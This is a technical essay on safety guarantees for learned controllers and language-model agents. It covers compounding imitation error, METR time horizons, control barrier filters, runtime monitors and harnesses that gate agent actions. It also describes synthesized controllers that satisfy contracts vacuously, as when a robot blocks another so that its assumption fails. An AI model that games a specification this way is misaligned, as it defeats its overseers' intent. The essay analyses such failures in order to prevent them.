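With continuous actions, such as steering angles, an imitator cannot match the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of an expert whose action depends on a single number between 0 and 1. After n examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the right action everywhere and still almost never choose exactly the right one. The paper proves that the remaining errors can grow exponentially even if the plant is stable.

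In the paper's setting, the expert provides n recordings of H steps each. The learner does not know the plant's dynamics and cannot interact further with the plant or the expert before it acts. Training error is the imitator's error in the states that the expert visits. Execution error is how much worse than the expert the imitator performs when it acts by itself. The environment is about as benign as control theory allows, because disturbances die out exponentially both when the plant is left alone and when the expert controls it. The plant and the expert are also smooth and deterministic.

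The proof uses two plants that look identical in the recordings, each with two state variables, x and y. With the paper's free parameter set to 0.4, the plants are as follows.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + action on x | −0.9x + 0.6y + action on x |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + action on y | 0.2y + action on y |
| Expert's action on x | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
| Expert's action on y | 0.6x | none |

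Both plants return to rest when left alone. Plant A does so only because x and y affect each other. A positive x lowers y, and the lower y then pulls x back. Each expert also stabilises its own plant by bringing x to zero in one step. In the recordings x is already zero, so both experts apply −0.6y and both plants respond identically. The learner can therefore learn from the recordings to apply −0.6y, but not what to do when x is not zero.

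Copying −0.6y cancels the influence of y on x that had kept plant A stable, so the imitator itself has to correct errors in x. If it applies k times x, each step multiplies an error in x by 1.4 + k in plant A and by −0.9 + k in plant B. The table lists these multipliers without their signs because only their size matters.

| Imitator's correction k | Growth factor in plant A | Growth factor in plant B |
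|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (expert A's choice) | 0 | 2.3 |
| −0.25 (best compromise) | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0 (no correction) | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 (expert B's choice) | 2.3 | 0 |

No value of k works for both plants. Even the best compromise lets errors grow by 15 percent per step, or more than a millionfold over 100 steps. Sending no commands would keep both plants stable, but the imitator would fail to copy the expert's response to y.

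To produce an error in x, the full construction adds a region where the expert's action is a curved function that the learner can only approximate. Half of the runs start in this region. The expert moves from there to zero in one step, but the learner misses slightly in the x direction, and the recordings contain no examples of correcting an error in that direction.

Simchowitz and colleagues use this pair to derive a lower bound on the execution error of "simple" policies, which are smooth, react only to the current state, and add at most random noise that does not depend on the state. Every algorithm that produces such policies has an execution error of at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ × ε on some plant in the family, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps and ε is the training error that a good learner can achieve. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at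 200. If the training error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recordings, each additional 100 steps requires about 130 times as many recordings to keep the bound at the same level. The bound holds however the algorithm uses the recordings, so it also applies to reinforcement learning on the same data.

The theorem concerns a specially constructed family of plants and does not predict that any particular robot will fail. But it shows that low training error and a stable plant are not enough for a certificate, even if the expert keeps the plant stable. The certificate must show that the plant is stable under the imitator's control. If it is, the execution error is at most a fixed multiple of the training error, whatever the horizon. For example, the multiple is 30 if disturbances shrink by 10 percent per step from the start and the policy's output never changes faster than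 its input. Engineers who know the dynamics can restrict training to policies that keep the plant stable, but the learner in the theorem cannot, because it has no way to identify the plant.

### Simulations and remedies

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained several kinds of policy on the stable construction. A standard neural network trained by behaviour cloning got worse at the task during training, even as its error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions did better than any learned policy. They caused larger errors at first, but the plant's stability kept those errors from accumulating.

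Two techniques common in robotics improved on ordinary behaviour cloning. A diffusion policy generates each action by refining random noise in stages, so its randomness can depend on the state. Action chunking plans several actions together and carries them out without checking the state in between. Diffusion policies with chunks of four or eight actions worked better than a diffusion policy alone. Chunking avoided exponential error growth, which the paper attributes to the plant's stability during each chunk. The same reasoning suggests that long chunks are dangerous on an unstable plant. If errors grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, eight steps without feedback multiply them by more than 25.

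A smaller example shows why it can help to go beyond simple policies. Suppose an error x becomes either 1.1x or −1.1x at the next step, and the imitator does not know which. If it alternates between adding and subtracting 1.1x, one of the two actions removes the error completely. At worst, the wrong action comes first and multiplies the error by 2.2. An imitator with memory can work out the sign by comparing its last action with the result. Choosing by coin flip also tends to succeed, but there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the error remains after ten steps and has grown more than 2,600-fold. For a broad class of smooth random policies, the paper proves that execution error in its construction still falls more slowly than training error as data accumulate, because rare runs go badly wrong.

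No choice of policy removes the problem when the plant itself can be unstable. For some plants that diverge when left alone but are stable under the expert, any algorithm that learns only from recordings can have an execution error as high as a constant times 2ᴴ × ε, again up to a ceiling, even if its policy has memory or uses any kind of randomness. For a horizon of 20 steps, 2ᴴ is about a million. The proof requires a plant with many state variables, about 30 for that horizon, because tricks like alternation can still work on very small plants.

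Better recordings can help even when the plant is unstable. If the expert's states are spread out in every direction, for instance because someone adds random disturbances during the demonstrations, the recordings show how to correct errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the execution error of plain behaviour cloning then grows at most linearly with the horizon, if the expert keeps the plant stable and the training error is small enough. However, someone must deliberately push a real plant off course, and the pushes must be small enough for the expert and the actuators to recover.

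### The 0.99¹⁰⁰ argument about language-model agents

According to a popular argument, language-model agents are bound to fail at long tasks because they take many actions in a row and their errors compound. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, then 100 steps all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and 1,000 steps almost never all succeed.

The calculation assumes a constant, independent error rate and no correction, as does the horizon formula of Sinha and colleagues. In the table, the error rate is still 1 percent, but the agent can repair some of its mistakes before they do lasting harm.

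| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

This still treats every unrepaired mistake as fatal. If the agent can return to a mistake later and has an even chance of fixing it at each step, it is off track only about 2 percent of the time, whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000. Errors then fade, as they do with a growth factor below 1. But correction is not guaranteed, and mistakes can make further mistakes more likely, as they did for some models in the running-sum experiments.

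Measurements of real agents do not fit the simple argument well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

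A person making one decision a minute on such a task would make 1,620 decisions in 27 hours. An agent that was right 99 percent of the time and never corrected itself would have less than a one in ten million chance of finishing. To succeed half the time without correction, it could make only about one mistake in 2,300 decisions. So the agents must make far fewer mistakes than the argument supposes, repair most of them, or need far fewer decisions than a person does, but the time horizon doesn't show which.

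Older METR results suggest that failure depends mostly on whether a task contains something the agent cannot do, rather than on random slips. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had an even chance of success, all six attempts would have the same outcome on only about 3 percent of tasks.

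Task length is also a poor substitute for a count of steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models barely changes as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, whereas a constant error rate per minute would make the longer tasks much harder. Difficulty rises again beyond 30 minutes, so going from 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger advance than going from 3 minutes to 30.

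The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people shifts horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62. The estimated doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis.

Even an exact time horizon would be a poor measure of safety, because a system that fails half the time is not nearly safe enough for most purposes. If failures arrived at a constant rate, a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would correspond to a 99 percent horizon of about 23 minutes. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

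### Tasks without checkable answers

METR's original tasks are well suited to error correction. They are self-contained, mostly involve software, and have clear success criteria that a program can evaluate. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent can run the code, see that something is wrong and try again, using test results as a controller uses its sensors. Without such feedback, an agent may not notice its errors, so results from these tasks are weak evidence of how well agents recover when feedback is missing.

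Models do worse when the checks are weaker. METR found that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole instead of by an automatic test. For the November update, METR added tasks that require judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI models. Its staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

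Evidence from actual workplaces is similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares workplace results with time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. These ratios rely on extrapolations rather than direct measurements by METR, and some workplace tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

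Training may be widening the gap between AI performance on tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on other tasks.

These results do not show that agents are bound to fail at long tasks without checks. An agent may do badly because it lacks context or makes one poor judgement early on, even if its errors do not accumulate. Time horizons and completion rates cannot separate these causes, because they measure only whether the agent succeeded in the end. A more direct test would plant a mistake at a known point in a long task, then record how often the agent finds it, how many steps it takes to recover and how much damage remains.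 These measurements would correspond to DAgger's constant u, and a certificate would need them for the environment where the agent will work. An agent that repairs most of its mistakes in a program with good tests might repair few in a project whose results arrive months later.

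## Safety filters and contracts with the environment

In control engineering, a safety filter is a separate component that can keep an agent operating safely even when the agent makes mistakes. It checks each action the main controller proposes, passes it on if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe one. The main controller can be an unverified neural network, because the safety proof concerns only the filter. The proof depends on what the filter's designers know about the plant and its environment.

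### The control barrier condition

Many filters use a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define for plants of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f describes how the state x changes by itself, and g describes the effect of the action u. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside a region C, zero on its edge and negative outside, so h(x) measures the remaining safety margin. It is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available action satisfies

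dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The designer also chooses α, which is zero when h is zero and increases with h. If α(h) = 0.5h, the margin can shrink at a rate of at most 50 percent of its current value per second, and on the edge of C it cannot shrink at all. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action, so it leaves a proposal that already satisfies it unchanged.

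Ames and colleagues state that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the system in C forever. If noise pushes the system slightly outside C, the controller brings it back.

The designer must supply h, engineers must supply f, g and the actuator limits, and someone must say how large any disturbances can get. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, and a fallback in case its calculation fails. Stopping is not always a safe fallback, since a robot that brakes abruptly may spill a hot drink on someone. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that most filters assume the hazards are already known, which is a poor fit for homes full of unfamiliar objects.

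### The recoverable set

The hardest ingredient to get right is usually h, because the states that look safe are often not the states that the system can keep safe. Take a plant with a growth factor of 1.1 and an actuator of limited strength:

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u, with u between −1 and 1

Suppose the safety limits are at −20 and 20. At x = 10, the plant moves to 11 by itself, and the strongest correction brings it back to exactly 10. The controller can hold the state there but cannot reduce it. It can bring x back towards zero only while x is strictly between −10 and 10. Once x exceeds 10, its distance from 10 grows by 10 percent per step even at full correction. From x = 10.1, the controller can keep the system within its safety limits for at most 48 more steps.

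The recoverable set contains the states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system in the safe set forever. Here it runs from −10 to 10. In general, it runs from −1/(a − 1) to 1/(a − 1), where a is the growth factor, so with a growth factor of 1.5 it would run only from −2 to 2. Raising the safety limits from 20 to 200 would not enlarge it.

Adding a disturbance of up to 0.5 per step, which the controller cannot measure in advance, shrinks the bound to (1 − 0.5)/0.1 = 5. In the worst case, the disturbance pushes outward at every step and cancels half of the correction.

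| Largest disturbance | Recoverable set |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 10 |
| 0.25 | −7.5 to 7.5 |
| 0.5 | −5 to 5 |
| 0.75 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| 0.9 | −1 to 1 |
| above 0.91 | empty |

In the last row, a single disturbance can carry the state from zero to a point from which the actuator cannot bring it back.

For a plant that moves in steps, the barrier condition becomes h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x(t)), where γ is the largest share of the margin that one step may use. Without disturbances, h(x) = 10 − |x| is a valid barrier. If x is 8.9 and the main controller proposes u = 0.5, the next state would be 10.29. A filter with γ = 1 reduces the action to 0.21, which takes the state to 10. A more cautious filter with γ = 0.2 requires an action of −0.67 or lower.

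A designer who used the safety limits themselves, with h(x) = 20 − |x|, would get a filter that intervenes too late. With γ = 1, it would accept every positive proposal until x passed 17.3, long after recovery had become impossible. Above 19.1, no available action would satisfy the condition.

### Barriers that nobody has checked

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that robotics researchers often choose h from the geometry of the scene, such as the distance to an obstacle, and then cite the barrier theorem without proving that a suitable action always exists. Kim calls such a function a candidate barrier. Unless someone checks it against the real actuator limits, the safety claim means only that the system is safe if some controller keeps it safe.

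Kim's main example is a robot with bounded acceleration approaching a wall. A robot that touches the wall while still moving towards it satisfies the position limit at that moment, but no finite force can prevent the collision. The recoverable set therefore depends on speed as well as position. If p is the robot's distance to the wall, v its speed towards the wall and u its maximum deceleration, the robot must keep p ≥ v²/(2u). At 10 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it must be at least 10 metres from the wall.

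Many published demonstrations avoid the difficulty because their systems remain safe when the controller does nothing. Kim calls such systems passively safe. A common simplified model treats a robot's velocity as the command, so a zero command stops it instantly. In a room with fixed obstacles, such a robot needs no sophisticated filter, and its success is little evidence of how a robot with inertia would do. Moving obstacles make even this model hard, because safety then requires a limit on their speed.

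Ames and colleagues describe a way to construct a valid barrier from a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking. For each state, the designer works out what would happen if the manoeuvre began immediately, and sets h to the smallest safety margin along the way. This excludes states from which the manoeuvre would fail, though it may also exclude some that a better manoeuvre could save. For linear plants with suitable safety limits, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact region in which the filter's calculation has a solution. Finding a large valid barrier remains difficult for complicated plants.

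### Disturbances larger than planned

Even a valid barrier can offer little protection against a disturbance that its designer left out. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give the example of a plant

dx/dt = −x + x²u

with the safety limit x ≤ 2. Doing nothing is safe, because x then shrinks towards zero. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to u, the state grows without limit from x = 2. Solving the equation shows that it does so in about 0.7 seconds. The certificate for u = 0 was correct and had no tolerance for this error.

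Their remedy is to make the controller push back harder where disturbances have more effect. With u = −x², they prove that the system stays within

x ≤ 2 + d²/4

where d is the largest disturbance. The guaranteed region ends at 2 without disturbances, at 2.25 when d = 1 and at 3 when d = 2. Kolathaya and Ames call this property input-to-state safety. In general, the guarantee changes from h(x) ≥ 0 to h(x) ≥ −w(d), where w is zero without disturbances and increases with their size. This is a precise form of graceful degradation.

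A guarantee of staying within a wider region is still a weaker guarantee. If a wall is at x = 2, guaranteeing x ≤ 2.25 does not prevent a collision, so designers must place the barrier some way inside the real limit. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) improves on this with a correction that keeps the original region safe under small errors and widens it only under larger ones. The designer needs to know the size of the errors to calculate what the controller guarantees, but not to build it. However, such a correction is guaranteed to exist for every valid barrier only if the actuators have no limits.

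With actuator limits, degradation is graceful only up to a certain disturbance size. In the plant with growth factor 1.1, the controller u = −1.1x cancels the whole state at each step, so only the latest disturbance remains. If disturbances never exceed d, the state stays between −d and d, a region that widens in proportion to d. This works up to d = 0.91. Above that, the controller needs more than the actuator's limit of 1, and persistent disturbances can drive the state away without limit. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, prove more generally that if even the strongest available action cannot satisfy the basic barrier condition in some state, no adjustment of the filter's tolerance for disturbances can help. This limit on strength applies in addition to the limit on disturbance rejection in Bode's integral.

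### Meeting a contract by breaking its assumption

In the examples so far, the environment broke an assumption without the system's involvement, but a system can also cause the failure itself. Software engineers often specify a system by an assume-guarantee contract, which has the same if-then form as a safety certificate: if the environment does A, the system does G. A system satisfies this contract whenever A is false, whether or not it does G, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. This is harmless if the system cannot influence A, but many systems can.

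The problem arises in reactive synthesis, where a program constructs a controller from A and G that satisfies the contract. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, illustrate it with a maze of two rows and three columns, with walls that block movement between the rows except in the middle column. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, so it must keep passing through the middle. A second robot could block the way permanently, so the contract assumes that this second robot keeps visiting the other two corners.

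A sensible strategy for the first robot is to wait until the second robot has moved out of the way, cross, and later do the same in the other direction. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a strategy in which the first robot waits until the second has gone to the upper row, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer visit that corner, so A is false and the contract holds. The tool has made no logical error, even though the first robot never completes its own task.

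Majumdar and colleagues fix this by adding a requirement, called non-conflictingness, that at every point during operation the environment must still have some way to fulfil the assumptions made about it. Their algorithm finds a controller that meets both the contract and this requirement, if one exists, and in the maze it produces the sensible strategy.

The repair takes more computing time and memory, although the main version's worst-case computation grows with problem size at the same rate as before. In a maze with 20 rows, the original algorithm took 21 seconds and produced a 64-state controller that blocked the second robot. The new algorithm took 201 seconds and produced a 5,799-state controller. When the rules let the second robot jump over the first, blocking was impossible and the two algorithms produced controllers of similar size.

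The requirement also assumes a very flexible environment. If the second robot has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it goes anywhere else, a non-conflicting controller may still block it. To prevent this, the model would have to include the battery. Testers cannot find the flaw by checking recorded runs one at a time, because the requirement concerns what the environment could have done as well as what it did.

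*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) reports the same thing on real hardware, a small robot that carried cargo between stations. An early version of its synthesised software assumed that the robot would eventually leave a station if it drove forward, and that its station sensor's reading would not change while it stood still. The robot sometimes drove forward, detected that it was still at the station and then stopped for ever. Standing still kept the sensor reading from changing, so the first assumption could not come true.

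Sensor errors caused worse behaviour. The controller also assumed that the robot would meet at most two low obstacles between stations. An unsteady distance reading near the sensor's threshold could be miscounted as more than two, which violated the assumption. This minor error released the controller from all its guarantees instead of letting it degrade gracefully, and the robot drove forward without avoiding obstacles.

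### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Self-driving cars need assumptions about people, who do not follow a specification. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that amounts to a contract between drivers. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

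gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed w. The rear car may take time ρ to react, accelerating at no more than a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car never brakes harder than B. The first three terms give the rear car's longest stopping distance, and the last gives the front car's shortest. The table shows the gap when both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a = 2 metres per second squared.

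| Hardest braking by front car (m/s²) | Weakest braking by rear car (m/s²) | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 23 m |
| 8 | 4 | 79 m |
| 10 | 4 | 90 m |
| 8 | 3 | 119 m |

If the engineers assume a limit of 8 and the front car brakes at 10, a rear car performing at its own worst case hits the front car at about 34 km/h. This is much slower than its original speed, so the rule degrades fairly gracefully. RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash caused by others if it can do so without causing another, which rules out some of the perverse behaviour that an if-then contract alone would allow.

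The defence of RSS is that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every collision. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot escape if one swerves into it, so a car required to be absolutely safe could never enter the motorway. The Mobileye researchers therefore promise only that the car will not cause an accident, and argue that there would be no collisions if everyone obeyed the rules. They also state their assumptions explicitly, so regulators can debate the values. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that such models should make about other road users, but does not set their values.

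Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast found in 2019 that the safe values depend heavily on slopes, curves, tyres and road surfaces, which all change how well a car can brake. The surface may also change during the manoeuvre, as when the front car brakes on dry road while the one behind is on ice. Assuming the worst everywhere would make the gaps so large that the car could hardly drive in traffic, because other drivers would keep cutting in. The researchers suggested dividing the operating conditions into many small categories with separate values. The proof then holds only if the car correctly recognises which category it is in.

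A more basic objection is that a car could meet its contract and still be involved in many collisions with careless drivers, and passengers care about whether they crash as well as who is to blame. RSS also takes the positions and speeds of other road users as inputs, so a car that fails to see a pedestrian can follow the rules and still hit them. The rules may still be useful, but a claim that a car complies with RSS needs separate evidence about the car's perception and about how often other drivers break the assumptions.

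### Monitoring assumptions during operation

One way to get such evidence is to monitor assumptions while the system runs. Some assumptions are easy to check. For example, one safety guarantee in the survey by Li and colleagues holds as long as no more than a fixed number of sensor readings go missing in any window of a given length, so a monitor only has to count missing readings. But sensing and perception accounted for only 8.5 percent of the assumption tags in that survey, so many published guarantees may not give a monitor anything specific to check.

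A monitor, like a supervisor, is useless if it raises the alarm too late. The earlier plant had a growth factor of 1.1 and a filter designed for disturbances of up to 0.5. With accurate measurements of the state, a monitor can compare the predicted next state with the actual one and detect a larger disturbance after a single step. Suppose a steady outward disturbance of 0.8 begins when x = 5, at the edge of the filter's region. The recoverable set for disturbances of that size reaches only to 2, so the state moves outward even at full correction. If the disturbance stops within ten steps, the controller can still bring the state back. After 11 steps the state is past 10, and recovery is impossible even if the disturbance stops. If the filter had kept the state below 2, the same alarm would have left plenty of time.

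Slow changes in the plant are harder to notice. If the growth factor rises from 1.1 to 1.2, the recoverable set without disturbances shrinks from 10 to 5. At x = 0.5, the two growth factors lead to next states that differ by only 0.05, which random disturbances between −0.5 and 0.5 easily hide. A monitor would need about 130 steps at that state for the difference to reach two standard errors. A good controller makes this worse because it keeps the state near zero, where the growth factor has the least effect on the next state.

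Violations of assumptions about rare events can take even longer to detect. If the rate of sensor faults triples from 1 to 3 per 1,000 steps, the monitor records on average only two extra faults in the first 1,000 steps. Other assumptions fail only at the moment of danger. For example, a following car cannot observe that the car in front can brake at 10 metres per second squared until that car does so. Designers need to build in a margin for such assumptions beforehand.

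Designers can also make controllers tolerate brief violations of their assumptions. Maoz and Ringert mention a synthesis method by Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu that allows safety assumptions to fail up to a fixed number of times. That could keep one false reading from cancelling all of a robot's obligations, but it makes the contract harder to satisfy.

### Certifying language-model agents

Language-model agents can also have a safety filter. When an agent proposes an action, such as changing a database record, software called a harness can accept, rewrite, delay or reject it. According to *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026), before designers can certify a harness, they must know which proposals the model can make in each situation, what the harness can observe when it decides, which interventions it can carry out, and which disturbances can follow. They also need a signal that shows whether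 an action took effect, and a fixed order of events in which the harness sees the proposal, then intervenes, and then the disturbance occurs.

The calculation resembles the one for the recoverable set. A state is safe if, for every possible proposal, the harness has some intervention that leads to another safe state under every possible disturbance. Hidden information makes this harder because the harness must use the same intervention in situations it can't tell apart, and that intervention must be safe in all of them.

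Zhong and Zhu prove that a designer can lose the whole certificate by discarding the agent's history. In one example, the agent makes one of two proposals, depending on its history. There are two safe states, and each proposal is harmless in one of them and disastrous in the other. If the model of the agent includes its history, some combinations of state and history are provably safe. If the model only lists the proposals that could occur in each state, neither state can be certified. But tracking everything that might be true takes a lot of computation. With N hidden states, an exact calculation may have to consider 2ᴺ − 1 sets of possibilities, or about a million for 20 states.

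To test the theory, they ran an agent on record-updating tasks with four versions of the harness, 450 runs each. The table covers the 428 runs per version in which the agent made only proposals that the designers had listed.

| Harness | Safety violations | Tasks completed | Completion certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| Cannot observe the state of the servers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
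| Cannot use some routes to the servers | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| Cannot check whether updates took effect | 0 | 410 | none |

The second version stayed safe by doing nothing, because only waiting was safe regardless of which server held the valid records. The fourth version often finished the task but could not prove that it had. After an unclear response, retrying might have made the same change twice, and moving on might have left it undone. A safety certificate alone would not show whether an agent is useful or has stalled.

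The other 22 runs, or 4.9 percent, broke the assumption about proposals. Zhong and Zhu include such failures in a bound. Let εₜ be an upper limit on the probability that any assumption fails at step t, whatever has happened before. If the agent starts in a state that the certificate covers, then over H steps

P(the system leaves the safe set) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_(H−1)

The bound holds even if the failures are not independent. With an ε of 0.001 per step, it is 10 percent after 100 steps and reaches 100 percent after 1,000, where it is no longer informative. The bound ignores recovery, so the real risk may be much lower. But without evidence of recovery, a limit of 1 percent over 1,000 steps requires an ε of at most 0.00001. Even if test steps were independent and representative of real use, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 steps without a failure.

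Zhong and Zhu warn against copying a failure rate from an experiment into the bound. The limit has to hold after every possible history, including one in which a user has discovered how to provoke the failure. No ε covers a type of failure that the designers never thought of. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would face the same difficulty, and they need a model of a much larger part of the world.

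## Actions that cannot be undone

A safety filter depends on someone knowing in advance which actions are dangerous. A learning agent often has to find out by trying them, which is acceptable only if it can recover from the bad ones. Most theorems about how well such an agent learns assume that it can recover.

### Diameter and regret

Learning theorists usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in one of S states and picks one of A actions. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The process is communicating if, for any two states, some policy eventually takes the agent from the first to the second. The diameter D is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number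 is largest. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a process is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite.

In 2010, Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published a well-known guarantee for an algorithm called UCRL2. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and transition probability, assumes the most favourable combination, and acts on it. This optimism drives it towards whatever it has not yet tried. As Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, state the result, the regret after T steps in any communicating process is at most about

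D × S × √(AT)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The algorithm does not need to know D. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the average loss with its constant, as at most 34 × D × S × √(A ln(T/δ)/T) with probability above 1 − δ. The constant is large. For a robot with 20 positions, 4 moves and a diameter of 10, the formula guarantees an average loss below 0.1 only after about 560 billion steps (with δ = 0.05), although the algorithm may do much better in practice.

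Suppose the robot can fall into a pit, and each attempt to climb out succeeds with probability q. Climbing out takes 1/q attempts on average, so the diameter D is at least 1/q. If q falls from 0.1 to 0.001, this minimum rises from 10 to 1,000. The bound on average loss after T steps is proportional to D/√T, so the same guarantee takes about 10,000 times as many steps. If q is zero, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Fruit and colleagues improve the dependence on D to √D, but that is also infinite when q is zero.

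Some one-way moves are harmless. *REGAL* (2012) extends the result to weakly communicating processes, where the agent may leave some states for good, but only those it would eventually leave under any policy. It also replaces D with a smaller quantity that depends on how much the starting state affects the best policy's total reward. Neither change covers a pit that the agent could have avoided. More recent work often keeps the original assumption; for example, *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) covers only communicating processes.

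An infinite diameter can be a problem even without a pit. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes an agent that can earn an average of 1/2 per step where it is, or keep trying a door that leads to a reward of 1 per step. The door opens with probability ε, which may be zero. After 1,000 failed attempts, the agent still can't rule out an ε of 0.0001, so it has to keep trying the door some of the time. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can achieve regret that grows only logarithmically in this setting, and its own algorithm's regret grows as √T, where T is the number of steps. The agent can still leave the door at any time, though, and lose only the time it spent there.

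### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives an example called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, and consider a second world in which the actions are swapped. Whatever probabilities the agent uses for its first choice, in at least one of the two worlds it goes to Hell with probability at least 1/2. Its expected regret in that world over T steps is at least (T − 1)/2, which grows in proportion to T. No algorithm can avoid this, because the agent can learn which action is which only by making a choice it cannot undo.

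Researchers avoid the problem by adding assumptions. Many reset the agent to its starting state at regular intervals, so a catastrophe ruins at most one episode. This is realistic for a video game but not for a car. Others give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of the catastrophic actions or one policy that is known to be safe. Safety filters belong to this group because their designers supply the recoverable set.

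A less visible approach changes the definition of regret. Some papers compare the agent with a reference policy on the states the agent reached. Every action in Hell earns the same reward, so by this measure an agent there makes no further mistakes and counts as successful. Plaut and colleagues instead let the reference policy follow its own path from the same starting point. If the reference policy goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. Both measures are called regret in the literature, so a reader told only that a learner has "vanishing regret" can't tell whether it avoided disaster or merely behaved sensibly afterwards. The same issue arose in imitation learning, where a permanent mistake made DAgger's recovery constant as large as the horizon.

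### Average and total risk

Even when a definition counts catastrophes, averaging can obscure them. Most learning guarantees require only that the average regret per step approaches zero. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) requires total regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows. In its model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The table shows why the difference matters for an agent that faces the same risk at each of T steps.

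| Risk per step | Total risk over 10,000 steps | Total risk over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1/T | 63% | 63% |
| 1/T^1.25 | 9.5% | 3.1% |

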